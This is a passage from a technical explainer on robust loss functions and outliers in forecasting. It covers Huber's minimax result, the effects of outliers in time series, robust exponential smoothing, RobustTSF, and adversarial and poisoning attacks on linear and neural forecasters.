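where T(F) is the estimate for data with distribution F, and Δ(x) is a distribution with all its probability at x. For an estimate that minimises one of these losses, the influence function is the pull at x divided by a constant. It therefore has the same shape as the corresponding column in the table.

For standard normal data, the influence function is x for the mean, 1.25 for the median at every positive x, and at most 1.64 for the Huber estimate with threshold 1.345. If 1% of the data lies at 50, the mean therefore moves by 0.5, the Huber estimate by about 0.016 and the median by about 0.013.

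The breakdown point is the smallest share of false data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One false reading can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n for n readings and approaches zero as n grows. The median of five readings withstands two false values but not three, and its breakdown point approaches one half in large samples. Loh instead uses the largest share that an estimate can withstand, which has the same limits. No estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data has a higher breakdown point than the median.

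An estimate can have a low breakdown point even when its loss function limits the pull of each false value. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasts based on quantile loss as generally more robust than those based on squared loss, because quantile loss grows only linearly. This description fits the median but not extreme quantiles. In the five readings, the 0.9 quantile is 60, which is the false value. In large samples, false data can move this quantile arbitrarily far once their share passes 10%, so the upper endpoint of a prediction interval is much easier to corrupt than its centre.

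The influence function also becomes less accurate as the share of false data grows. If 10% of the data is false and lies far above the rest, the influence function predicts that the median will move by 0.125 standard deviations, but it actually moves by 0.140. Loh repeats a standard textbook's rule of thumb that such predictions are quite accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to about half.

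### Huber's game

In 1964, Peter Huber proved that his loss is the statistician's best choice in a game against an opponent. The good readings are independent draws from a normal distribution with an unknown centre and a standard deviation of 1. The statistician chooses a loss for estimating the centre, and the opponent replaces a share ε of the distribution with any other distribution that is symmetric about the same centre. The statistician wants the estimate to have a low asymptotic variance, and the opponent wants it to have a high one. The asymptotic variance is the variance of the estimate in large samples multiplied by the number of readings.

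If ψ(r) is the pull, the asymptotic variance is

V = average of ψ(r)² / (average slope of ψ)²

With squared loss, the opponent can make V arbitrarily large. For example, if 10% of the readings have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, V is 0.9 + 0.1 · 100 = 10.9, compared with 1 for clean data.

The opponent's best strategy against Huber's loss with threshold k is to place all its readings beyond k on both sides. Each reading then adds the maximum, k², to the numerator and nothing to the average slope. Moving the readings farther out gives the opponent no further advantage.

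Huber's proof uses the opponent's least favourable choice, which makes the whole distribution normal in the middle and exponential in the tails. Huber's loss gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for this distribution, so no other loss has a lower asymptotic variance against it. The opponent cannot raise the variance above that level while the statistician uses Huber's loss. Neither player can gain by changing their choice, and Huber's loss is therefore minimax. The right threshold satisfies

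1/(1 − ε) = P(k) + 2φ(k)/k

where P(k) is the probability that a standard normal value lies within k of zero and φ is the normal density. The threshold is 1.95 when ε is 1%, 1.40 when it is 5% and 1.14 when it is 10%.

UBC's *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, gives a formula for the worst case:

worst variance = V₀/(1 − ε) + ε · γ²/(1 − ε)²

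V₀ is the variance on clean data, and γ is the gross-error sensitivity (GES), the largest size that the influence function reaches. For ε = 10%, the results are:

| Estimate | Variance on clean data | Worst variance, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | unlimited |
| Huber, threshold 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |

Protection against 10% false data raises the variance of the estimate on clean data by only 8%. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) shows how this increase changes with the threshold, from zero for the mean to 57% for the median.

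Symmetry is the least realistic assumption in the theorem. A stuck sensor or an attacker will often produce errors in one direction. If 10% of the readings are far too high, the Huber estimate in the table moves up by about 0.17. With 1,000 readings, its standard deviation is only about 0.04, so most of the error is bias, which more readings will not reduce. Among estimates that shift along with the data, the median has the smallest worst-case bias, which is 0.14 in this case.

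The UBC notes describe Huber's problem as "just a nice mathematical elaboration" and present one that Frank Hampel solved a few years later as preferable. Hampel minimised the variance on clean data subject to a limit on the influence function, an approach that requires no assumption about the false readings. The solution is again Huber's loss. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar return to Huber's problem but allow asymmetric false data, and look for the best compromise between bias and variance.

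Collins's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter in the Presence of Asymmetry* (1976) allowed asymmetry only in the tails of the distribution. It found that, under the best loss function, a value's pull on the estimate returns to zero when its error is large, as it does with Tukey's. Collins also proved that the estimate from a standard search starting at the median converges to the true centre as the sample grows.

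The theorem also assumes a known standard deviation. Li and Zamar solved the problem for an unknown one in 1991, according to the UBC notes. The assumption of independence is still a serious restriction for forecasting, because successive values of a time series usually depend on one another.

### The loss also decides what is forecast

When outcomes are asymmetric, changing the loss changes the target even if every record is correct. Squared loss targets the mean and absolute loss targets the median. Suppose a shop sells 0, 0, 0 and 10 units of a spare part in four weeks. The mean is 2.5 and the median is 0. A forecast of 0 has a lower total absolute error than a forecast of 2.5 (10 compared with 15) but a higher total squared error (100 compared with 75).

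A manager who adds up weekly forecasts to plan a year's purchases would order 130 units using the mean and none using the median. Huber's loss with a threshold of 2 gives a weekly forecast of 0.67, or about 35 units a year. The usual way of setting the threshold makes the shortfall worse, because it scales the threshold to the median distance from the median. That distance is 0 in these data, so the threshold is also 0 and the Huber estimate becomes the median.

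The records in this example contain no mistakes, but the robust losses discount the sale of 10 because it is rare, just as they discounted the false reading of 60. A forecaster who wants the total therefore needs the mean, and has to find false values in some other way. One who wants to avoid running out can use quantile loss at a high level such as 0.9, which gives 10 here but has the low breakdown point described above.

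Some developers deliberately give large errors extra weight. *Predicting Forecast Error for the HRRR Using LSTM Neural Networks* (2025), which trains networks to predict the errors of a US weather model, uses such a loss because standard losses tend to neglect large errors. This is sensible if the extreme values in the records are real, but if they are instrument faults, the loss does more damage than squared loss would.

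The same issue arises when models are tested. Forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, so comparing models by mean absolute error favours those trained with absolute loss, even when users need the mean.

### Extreme outcomes in probabilistic forecasts

A developer who fits or scores a probabilistic forecast usually chooses between two losses. If p is the forecast density and y is the outcome, the logarithmic score is −log p(y). The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at y, added up over all values. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) gives an equivalent form:

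CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ · average of |X − X*|

where X and X* are independent draws from the forecast. For a point forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error, as *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) notes. Lower is better for both scores as written here.

For a standard normal forecast, an outcome of 5 gives a logarithmic score of 13.4 and a CRPS of 4.4. An outcome of 50 gives about 1,251 and 49.4. The CRPS grows linearly, while the logarithmic score grows with the square of the outcome because the normal density has that square in its exponent. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) points out that neither is robust in the strict sense, because both grow without limit.

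A false value can affect the logarithmic score less than the CRPS when the forecast distribution has heavier tails than the normal. For example, if the forecast is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, changing the outcome from 5 to 50 raises the logarithmic score only from 5.5 to 14.5, while the CRPS still rises by about 45. A developer who keeps the logarithmic score can therefore limit the effect of false values by choosing a heavier-tailed forecast distribution.

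A normal distribution fitted to the five readings by logarithmic score has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20. Its 90% interval, from about −13 to 53, is far too wide for the good readings and does not include the false one.

A severe penalty is desirable for some uses but not others. The logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability, which may suit a health agency that must not be surprised by an epidemic. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS may seem lenient in some settings. With a severe penalty, though, a good forecaster can be ranked last because of a single data-entry error.

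### Experiments with neural networks

Mahato and Lineesh (2026), in *Designing a Robust, Bounded, and Smooth Loss Function for Improved Supervised Learning*, trained small neural networks on four series with five losses. They added outliers to 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. Besides squared, absolute and Huber loss, they tested log-cosh, a smooth relative of Huber's, and their own RoBoS-NN, whose pull falls back towards zero for large errors. The mean absolute errors at the lowest and highest rates were:

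| Series | Outliers | Squared | Absolute | Huber | Log-cosh | RoBoS-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily minimum temperature | 0% | 2.27 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| | 30% | 3.32 | 4.10 | 3.32 | 2.86 | 2.63 |
| Electricity load | 0% | 58.4 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| | 30% | 109.5 | 164.7 | 119.7 | 104.4 | 92.3 |
| Monthly sunspots | 0% | 20.8 | 20.9 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| | 30% | 39.6 | 66.2 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 32.7 |
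| Daily gold price | 0% | 22.7 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| | 30% | 8.1 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 5.1 |

RoBoS-NN had the lowest mean absolute error in 14 of the 16 contaminated cases, but this is weak evidence for its loss function. Mahato and Lineesh added the outliers before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the scores partly measure how well each network matched false outcomes. They tuned RoBoS-NN's parameters separately for each outlier rate but report no such tuning for Huber's threshold. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

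Some of the figures are also hard to believe. With Huber's loss, the error on gold prices fell from 23.4 to 4.8 when 30% of the data became outliers. In two other cases the reported root-mean-square error is lower than the mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible.

An older experiment, in *RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024), suits this question better because it corrupted only the training data and tested on clean data. It used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series one step at a time. With clean training data on electricity use, the mean absolute error was 0.187 standard deviations with squared loss and 0.182 with absolute loss. Replacing 30% of the training readings with a constant, as when a failed sensor reports zero, raised the errors to 0.305 and 0.225. On traffic data, the same corruption gave errors of 0.446 and 0.295, but adding a constant to 30% of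 the readings instead gave almost equal errors of 0.233 and 0.231.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that absolute loss is robust to both kinds of error in the outcomes if fewer than half are false. They assume that the forecast's distances from the true and false values always add up to the same total. This is true only if the forecast lies between the two values, which a forecaster cannot ensure when outcomes are noisy. If 30% of outcomes are far too high, minimizing absolute loss gives the 71% quantile of the true outcomes instead of their median.

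These errors come from the best of 30 passes through the training data, chosen on the clean test set, which forecasters don't have in practice. With a constant added to 30% of the electricity readings, the error with absolute loss rose from 0.206 at the best pass to 0.245 at the last, while the error with squared loss rose from 0.239 to 0.258. The advantage of absolute loss therefore shrank from 0.033 to 0.013.

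A likely reason is that a large network can eventually fit the false values. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) reports simulations in which models trained with Huber's loss reached zero training error on contaminated data once they had enough parameters, meaning that they reproduced every false outcome exactly. Models trained with Tukey's loss did not reach zero, because outcomes beyond the cut-off had no influence on the fit.

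Huber's guarantee weakens when a model has many parameters, even if it has too few to fit every observation. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) shows that with two observations per parameter, the worst-case variance becomes infinite at about 19% contamination, compared with 50% when estimating a single constant.

Huber's loss can still be useful on ordinary data. *TStruct* (2026) reports that combining it with a loss on the series' frequencies gave its forecasting model lower errors than squared loss on all seven datasets. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two losses. *TStruct*'s tests with injected noise compared network designs instead of loss functions.

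A robust loss affects a forecaster only during fitting, so a false last reading can still distort the next forecast. *Robust LSTM*, a 2025 conference abstract, replaces squared loss with Huber loss and reports a further improvement from also cleaning the readings.

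## Why outliers are harder to handle in time series

The five readings in the last section were independent measurements of one quantity, so the false one produced only one large error. In a time series, forecasters use each reading to predict later ones, so a single false reading can cause several large errors. A reading that looks false may also be the start of a real change.

### Additive and innovation outliers

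In 1972 the statistician A. J. Fox distinguished outliers that affect a single observation from outliers that also affect the observations after it. Stockinger and Dutter give a model for each case in their survey, *Robust Time Series Analysis*. Let x(t) be the true value and y(t) the recorded one.

- **Additive outliers:** y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v(t) is zero for most readings. In practice, v(t) differs from zero in about 1% to 25% of them. False values may be isolated, like a typing error, or come in patches when an instrument malfunctions for a while.
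- **Innovation outliers:** the record is correct, but the disturbances that drive the series sometimes take very large values.

A forecaster should ignore an additive outlier but follow an innovation outlier. As the first section showed, a last reading of +5 looks the same in both cases, but the next reading often shows which kind it was. With a coefficient of 0.8, the next reading will be near 0 if the true value was 0, and near 4 if the series rose to 5. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster who assumes an innovation outlier when the next reading is above 2, and an additive one otherwise, will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

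With a coefficient of 0.2, the two possibilities are 0 and 1, and the best cutoff between them is wrong 31% of the time. The mistake also matters less, because the forecasts differ by only 1. Either way, the evidence arrives one step too late to use in the forecast.

### A false value is both target and predictor

Least squares fits the coefficient of a first-order autoregression by dividing two sums:

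a = Σ x(t−1) · x(t) / Σ x(t−1)²

Suppose that the correct records give 80/100 = 0.8. One of the readings is a 0 between two neighbours of 1, and a fault replaces it with 30. The 30 enters the fit as the target that follows the first 1, and again as the predictor of the second 1. Each role adds 30 to the upper sum, and the role of predictor also adds 30² to the lower one:

a = (80 + 60)/(100 + 900) = 0.14

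A correct reading of 10 now produces a forecast of 1.4 instead of 8.

Most of the damage comes from the 30 as a predictor. If it appeared only as a target, the coefficient would be 1.1, and if it appeared only as a predictor, 0.11. A false value of 100 would bring the coefficient down to 0.03. As the false value grows, the estimate goes to zero, whereas a mean would go to infinity. With a coefficient of zero, the model forecasts the long-run average whatever the last reading was.

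Patches of false values have the opposite effect. If a sensor sticks at 30 for ten readings that should all have been 0, the coefficient becomes (80 + 60 + 8,100)/(100 + 9,000), or 0.91. The series appears more persistent than it is because each false value predicts the next.

A real shock does little harm to the coefficient. If the series jumps from 1 to 30 and then falls by a fifth at each step, adding these readings to the same sums gives a coefficient of 0.81, because each value after the jump is four-fifths of the one before. Large real shocks can even make a fit more precise. Donatos and Meintanis (1998), in *Robust Estimators of Ar-Models*, simulated series of 100 readings and fitted them by several methods. One method minimises the median squared error, discards the readings with large errors, and applies least squares to the rest. Their measure of this method's variability fell from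 1.81 with normal disturbances to 0.38 with very heavy-tailed ones.

Additive outliers gave a different result. When about 1% of the readings contained errors ten times as large as the normal variation of the series, the bias measure rose from 2.0 to 11.6 for least squares and from 2.0 to 2.9 for the method that discards readings. With 5% false readings, it was 15.6 for least squares and 4.8 for the discarding method. None of the methods that Donatos and Meintanis tried removed the bias.

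### Why a robust loss is not enough

Huber's loss limits the pull of each error. In an autoregression, however, an observation's pull on the coefficient is the limited error multiplied by the predictor, and the predictor may itself be false. With a threshold of 2, the coefficient in the example satisfies

(80 − 100a) + 1 · 2 − 30 · 2 = 0

The term in brackets comes from the correct readings, assuming their errors stay within the threshold. The next term comes from the 30 as a target and the last from the 30 as a predictor. The solution is 0.22, hardly better than the 0.14 from least squares. Bustos (1982), in *General M-Estimates for Contaminated pth-Order Autoregressive Processes*, likewise warns that heavy-tailed contamination seriously affects both least squares and ordinary M-estimates, which only replace the squared loss with a robust one.

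Tukey's loss does better here. At a coefficient of 0.8, both large errors are past its cut-off and don't affect the fit, so the estimate stays near 0.8. Tukey's loss can still fail when false values are frequent. With a coefficient of 0.5, for example, each false +6 makes the next forecast too high by 3. Lowering the coefficient to zero removes all of these errors but makes all other forecasts slightly worse. If there are enough false values, the total loss is lowest with a coefficient near zero.

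Generalised M-estimators, which Denby and Martin studied for the first-order autoregression in 1979, limit the influence of large predictors as well as large errors. If predictors are capped at 5, the last term of the equation shrinks from 60 to 10 and the coefficient is 0.72.

This protection makes the estimate less precise when the outliers are real shocks. The step from 30 to 24 after such a shock is very informative about the coefficient, but a generalised M-estimator gives it less weight. In simulations by Stockinger and Dutter, ordinary M-estimators were more efficient than generalised ones under innovation outliers, while generalised M-estimators had much smaller errors under additive outliers. Statisticians can therefore test which type they have by fitting both to the same series. If the coefficients are very different, the outliers are probably additive.

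Autoregressions that use more past values are more vulnerable to outliers. When a model uses ten past values, a false reading affects up to 11 of the equations used in the fit, once as the value being predicted and ten times as a past value. Evenly spaced false readings would therefore spoil half the equations once they made up about 4.5% of the data, compared with the 50% that the median can withstand.

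### Stopping a false value from spreading

Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009), in *Robust estimation for ARMA models*, limit the damage to the period in which the false value occurs. They call their approach bounded innovation propagation. For a first-order autoregression, it works as follows:

1. Forecast the next reading from the last cleaned value.
2. Subtract the forecast from the reading to get the error.
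3. Leave the error unchanged if it is small, and reduce it if it is large.
4. Add the result to the forecast to get the new cleaned value.

In the example, the forecast after the first 1 is 0.8, so the reading of 30 has an error of 29.2. The function that Muler and colleagues used in their simulations reduces errors of more than three standard deviations to zero, so the cleaned value is 0.8 and the next forecast is 0.64. The error for the second 1 is then 0.36, whereas an ordinary autoregression would have forecast 24, an error of 23. This leaves only one large error, which a loss like Tukey's can handle.

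The benefit is greater for ARMA models, because the ordinary way of computing their errors carries each false value into all later errors. With a coefficient of 0.9 on the previous disturbance, 35% of the effect remains after ten steps. *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation* (2016), which builds on this work, shows that the cleaning rule confines the effect to a single period in such a model too.

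Muler and colleagues fit the series with and without the cleaning rule and keep whichever version fits better. On correct data, the version without cleaning wins once the sample is large enough, so the rule introduces no lasting bias. They tested the method on 500 simulated series of 200 readings with a true coefficient of 0.5. In the contaminated series, every tenth reading was too high by 4 or by 6. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated coefficient:

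| Method | No outliers | Outliers of 4 | Outliers of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0036 | 0.103 | 0.189 |
| Search for outliers, then refit | 0.0036 | 0.096 | 0.047 |
| Robust loss only | 0.0045 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| Robust loss with bounded propagation | 0.0042 | 0.014 | 0.0048 |

An estimate of zero for every series would have had an error of 0.25, so maximum likelihood was close to useless with outliers of 6. The robust loss in this test failed even though it levels off for large errors, as Tukey's does. Searching for outliers worked poorly because of masking, in which several similar outliers hide one another. With a stricter cut-off (about 3.5 standard deviations instead of 3), the search did no better than maximum likelihood on the contaminated series.

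Bounded propagation did worse with outliers of size 4 than with outliers of size 6, presumably because smaller false values are harder to tell from real ones. On correct data, its efficiency was 80% to 86% relative to maximum likelihood.

Muler and colleagues note that a robust loss has the same influence function with and without bounded propagation, because the two methods coincide when the share of false data is tiny. The influence function would therefore not have revealed the advantage of bounded propagation. When 10% of the data was false, the two methods' errors differed by a factor of up to 27.

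### Protecting the fit and protecting the input

Chen and Liu (1993) distinguish two ways an outlier makes forecasts worse. It biases the model's parameter estimates, and if it is recent, it also carries over directly into the forecast. *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* (1989) finds that the overall loss of accuracy is rather small unless the outlier is close to where the forecast starts.

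Suppose the series with a coefficient of 0.8 has disturbances with a standard deviation of 1, and one early reading out of 200 is wrong by 10. Least squares then gives a coefficient of about 0.68, which raises the average squared error of later one-step forecasts by only about 4%. If the last reading is wrong by 10 instead, the next forecast is off by almost 7. Even an early outlier makes prediction intervals about a third wider than they should be in this example, because the false value inflates the estimated noise.

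A false last reading can therefore distort the next forecast even when the fit is robust, and cleaning that reading does not correct a bad fit. The cleaning rule of Muler and colleagues can protect both the fit and the input if the forecaster also applies it to readings that arrive after fitting.

Cleaning outliers from a series does not always improve forecasts. *Outliers in Time Series*, a US Census Bureau study of 60 monthly series, identified outliers in 44 of them. Adjusting those outliers increased the average forecast error in 13 of the 44.

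### Robust exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing has very few parameters, so it shows clearly what cleaning the input achieves and costs. The forecaster keeps a level, which is also the forecast for every future step. After each reading, the level moves by a fixed share of the one-step error. With a weight of 0.3,

level ← level + 0.3 · (reading − level)

Suppose the true level and the forecaster's estimate of it are both 0 when a false reading of +5 arrives, followed by correct readings of 0. The estimate is too high by 1.5, then 1.05, then 0.735. If the forecaster clips the error at 1 before using it, the estimate is too high by only 0.3, then 0.21, then 0.147.

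Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, develop this idea into a full method, which also covers trends and seasons. They replace each reading with a cleaned value:

cleaned value = forecast + s · ψ((reading − forecast)/s)

Here s is the current estimate of the typical error. The function ψ leaves values between −2 and 2 unchanged and clips the rest to −2 or 2. Ordinary smoothing then continues with the cleaned value.

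The estimate of s must also be protected from outliers. Suppose s is 1 and a reading is off by 20. An older formula that averages absolute errors would raise s to 5.8 and the clipping limit from 2 to 11.6. The formula of Gelper and colleagues limits the effect of any single error on s, so s rises only to 1.14 and the limit to about 2.3.

False values in past data also distort the choice of weight. Forecasters usually choose the weight that gives the lowest squared error on past data. In the simulations, one-sided outliers lowered the average weight chosen this way from 0.36 to 0.14. Gelper and colleagues use a robust measure of error instead, and their average weight fell only from 0.39 to 0.37.

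In a simulation of 1,000 series with a slowly changing trend, the average squared error of the next forecast on clean data was 1.86 for the robust method and 1.76 for the ordinary one, so the robust method's error was about 6% higher. When about 5% of past readings had errors of around +20, the robust method's error was 2.21 and the ordinary method's was 32.26. Using the older formula for s raised the robust method's error to 16.96. The readings to be forecast contained no outliers.

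The difference was equally large in a real series of monthly sales of telephone extensions in part of Canada. A price promotion caused two very high values near the end of the series. Over the next five months, the mean squared error was 2,423 for ordinary smoothing and 37 for the robust version. This is one series and five forecasts, but it is a useful case because the outliers were genuine sales. The increase did not last, so for forecasting purposes the two values behaved like additive outliers.

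The robust method responds more slowly to a lasting change. Suppose the true level rises permanently from 0 to 5, with no noise. With a weight of 0.3, ordinary smoothing comes within 1 of the new level after five readings, while smoothing with errors clipped at 1 takes 14. Updating s shortens the delay because repeated large errors gradually widen the limit. If the limit starts at 1, the method of Gelper and colleagues takes nine readings. This method would follow a sensor stuck 5 too high in the same way.

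Gelper and colleagues acknowledge this loss after a level shift but do not measure it. The comparison also depends on the history. If past outliers have lowered the ordinary method's weight to 0.14, it needs 11 readings to come within 1 of the new level, so it loses its speed advantage.

Gelper and colleagues give no formula for prediction intervals. Crevits and Croux's R package *robets* extends the robust approach to a wider class of smoothing methods, including those with trends that level off.

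### RobustTSF

*RobustTSF*, the 2024 work whose comparison of squared and absolute loss appeared in the last section, is also a method for training neural networks on corrupted series. Cheng and colleagues assume that each training reading is false with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They define three types of anomaly:

- **Constant:** the true value plus a fixed amount.
- **Missing:** a fixed value, such as zero, whatever the true value was.
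- **Gaussian:** the true value plus a normally distributed error with a large variance.

All three leave the underlying process unchanged, so none of them is an innovation outlier.

Cheng and colleagues start from research on learning with noisy labels, where classifiers are trained on wrongly labelled examples, such as a photograph of a cat marked "dog". A loss is robust in this setting if minimising it on the noisy labels gives the same classifier as minimising it on the correct ones. Only the labels are wrong, and the photographs are correct. In forecasting, false readings appear in the history windows used as input as well as in the targets, and a robust loss deals only with those in the targets.

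One experiment kept the targets clean and placed false readings in different parts of the training windows. Without false readings, the error on electricity data was 0.182 standard deviations. With a fixed amount added to 20% of readings, it was still 0.182 when the false readings were at the start of the window, but 0.183 when they were in the middle and 0.219 when they were at the end. Traffic data showed the same pattern. A training window can therefore be almost as good as a clean one if its latest readings are correct.

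RobustTSF uses this finding to select training samples:

1. Fit a smooth trend to the whole series, using absolute distances so that outliers have little effect on it.
2. Score each training window by how far its latest readings are from the trend. In the main experiments, only a single reading near the end of the window counted.
3. Skip the window if the score is 0.3 standard deviations or more.
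4. Train on the remaining windows with absolute loss.

The table compares this with absolute loss alone and with an older procedure from 1994, which trains a forecaster, replaces readings far from its forecasts, and trains again. The figures are mean absolute errors on clean test data, in standard deviations, with 30% of training readings false except in the rows marked "none":

| Data | Anomaly | Absolute loss | Replace and retrain | RobustTSF |
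|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | None | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| | Constant | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.183 |
| | Missing | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| | Gaussian | 0.210 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Traffic | None | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| | Constant | 0.231 | 0.222 | 0.203 |
| | Missing | 0.295 | 0.280 | 0.243 |
| | Gaussian | 0.233 | 0.218 | 0.202 |

RobustTSF has the lowest error in every row. But on traffic data with missing values, a method that replaces suspicious readings during training had a lower error, 0.233, which is an exception to Cheng and colleagues' claim that RobustTSF outperforms all existing approaches. As before, these errors come from whichever pass through the training data gave the best result on the test set. At the last pass, RobustTSF had the lower error in that case too, with 0.250 against 0.285.

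Selection and the robust loss both contribute. On electricity data with 30% missing values, selection with absolute loss gave an error of 0.194, compared with 0.225 for absolute loss without selection and 0.249 for selection with squared loss.

The gains were smaller for forecasts four steps ahead. With a fixed amount added to 20% of the readings, RobustTSF lowered the error from 0.302 to 0.292. Without added anomalies, the reduction was slightly larger, from 0.292 to 0.280. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gains to faults already present in the sensor records. That is plausible, but skipping irregular windows might also help for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

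RobustTSF's advantage over absolute loss alone also shrank when false readings came in long runs. When a false reading had a 10% chance of being followed by another, RobustTSF had an error of 0.179, against 0.201 for absolute loss alone. When the chance was 90%, which produced runs of about ten, the errors were 0.198 and 0.206. This is probably because the fitted trend follows a long run of false values, so they no longer look unusual.

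Selecting windows by their distance from the trend has the same weakness as a generalised M-estimator, because it also removes windows that end in a real shock. The network is therefore trained on few examples of what happens after a sudden real change. The main experiments cannot show how much this matters, because none of the anomalies added to the training data were real shocks.

RobustTSF protects model training from outliers, but it doesn't protect the data the model forecasts from. The experiment on position suggests that the latest readings carry most of the useful information, so a false value among them is likely to do the most harm.

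## Adversarial perturbations of a forecaster's inputs

An attacker can shift a forecast without changing the model by altering the readings in the history window. An adversarial perturbation is a set of such changes, chosen to do as much harm as the perturbation budget allows. If the forecaster is linear, meaning that each forecast is a weighted sum of past readings, one can calculate the worst perturbation exactly.

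### The worst case for a linear forecaster

An attacker can shift an average much further than random errors of the same size can. If the forecast is the average of the last 100 readings, errors of size e with random signs typically shift it by about e/10, but an attacker who raises every reading by e shifts it by e.

For any linear forecaster, let w(i) be the weight on reading i and d(i) the change to that reading. The forecast then shifts by

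Σ w(i) · d(i)

If no change may be larger than e, no term can be larger than e · |w(i)|, so the shift is at most

e · Σ |w(i)|

The attacker reaches this bound by raising every reading with a positive weight by e and lowering every reading with a negative weight by e. Errors of size e with random signs typically shift the forecast by only e · √(Σ w(i)²). With n readings, the worst case is at most √n times this typical shift, and it reaches that maximum when all the weights have the same size. Tests with random noise can therefore greatly understate how far an attacker could shift the forecast, especially when the window is long.

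Other limits on the attacker give similar formulas. An attacker who may change only k readings, each by at most e, can shift the forecast by up to e times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. If the square root of the sum of squared changes is at most r, the largest shift is r · √(Σ w(i)²).

If an attacker can change each reading by at most e, a moving-average forecast shifts by at most e, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. Forecasters that extend trends are more vulnerable. The simplest extends the line through the last two readings by one step, which gives a forecast of 2 · x(t) − x(t−1), and an attacker can shift it by up to 3e. If a line is fitted to the last ten readings and extended ten steps ahead, an attacker can shift the forecast by up to about 4.4e.

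### Steering an autoregression towards a target

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models*, study an attacker who has limited influence over the readings that enter a model and tries to pull a series of forecasts towards a target series. The forecaster uses a fixed linear autoregression, which the attacker knows, and applies it repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Despite the title, this is not poisoning in the sense used here, because the model's parameters never change.

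The forecasts are linear in the readings, so their squared distance from the target is a quadratic function of the attacker's changes, which a computer can minimise exactly. For example, in the first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, only the last reading affects the forecasts. If the true readings are 0 and the attacker wants forecasts of 4, 4 and 4, the closest the attacker can get is 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0, by setting the last reading to 5.95.

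An attacker has more control over the forecasts of models that use more readings. If the forecast is 0.6 times the last reading plus 0.2 times the one before, false readings of 8 and −4 (the most recent first) make the first two forecasts both 4. The third forecast must then be 3.2. In general, an attacker with no budget limit can choose as many forecasts as the model uses past values, provided that the oldest of those values has a non-zero coefficient. The budget is usually too small for this, because few operators would overlook a jump from −4 to 8 in a series that normally stays near 0.

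Alfeld and colleagues give a tractable way to calculate the best attack under a range of goals and constraints. They report that their method works better than random changes or a greedy method on artificial and real series.

In *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2020) let the attacker change the process being forecast instead of the record of it. The attacker wants the forecasts to follow a target path with as little intervention as possible. For linear models, the solution is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for steering a system with little effort. For nonlinear models, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. An attacker who doesn't know the models can estimate them from data first.

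In this kind of attack, the attacker controls the forecast by changing the quantity being forecast. The forecast may still be perfectly accurate, because the change is real.

### Gradient attacks on neural networks

For a neural network, there is usually no formula for the worst perturbation. The general problem is to choose changes d that maximise

loss(f(x + d), y)

subject to the budget, where f is the forecaster, x is the true history and y is the outcome. If the attacker wants a particular false forecast, the problem is to minimise the distance between f(x + d) and that forecast.

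The usual approach uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the readings, which gives the effect of a tiny change to each one. Close to the true history, the gradient plays the same role as the weights of a linear forecaster. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for images, moves each reading once, by the full e, in whichever direction raises the loss.

A single large step can overshoot if the forecaster is not linear. Suppose changing a reading by d shifts the forecast by d − d². The slope at zero is positive, so the one-step method makes the largest allowed change. If the largest allowed change is 1, the forecast does not shift. The basic iterative method takes small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and cutting back any change that exceeds the budget. With steps of 0.1, it stops at a change of 0.5, which gives the largest possible shift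 of 0.25. Projected gradient descent is a version of this method that starts from a random point within the budget.

Adversarial perturbation methods came from research on images, and early work on forecasting mostly replaced the image with a time series and the classification loss with squared error. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) review this work in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* and argue that it neglects features specific to time series.

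### The unknown future

In the general problem, an attacker who alters a forecaster's input history doesn't know the outcome y, unlike someone who alters a photograph and knows its correct label. The attacker can instead use the model's forecast from the unaltered history as the reference, as in the threat model of Zhang and colleagues.

When the attacker uses the model's own forecast as the reference, the squared error and its gradient are both zero before any input changes. The one-step gradient method therefore leaves the inputs unchanged. A random starting point solves this problem, as does a target that differs from the model's own forecast.

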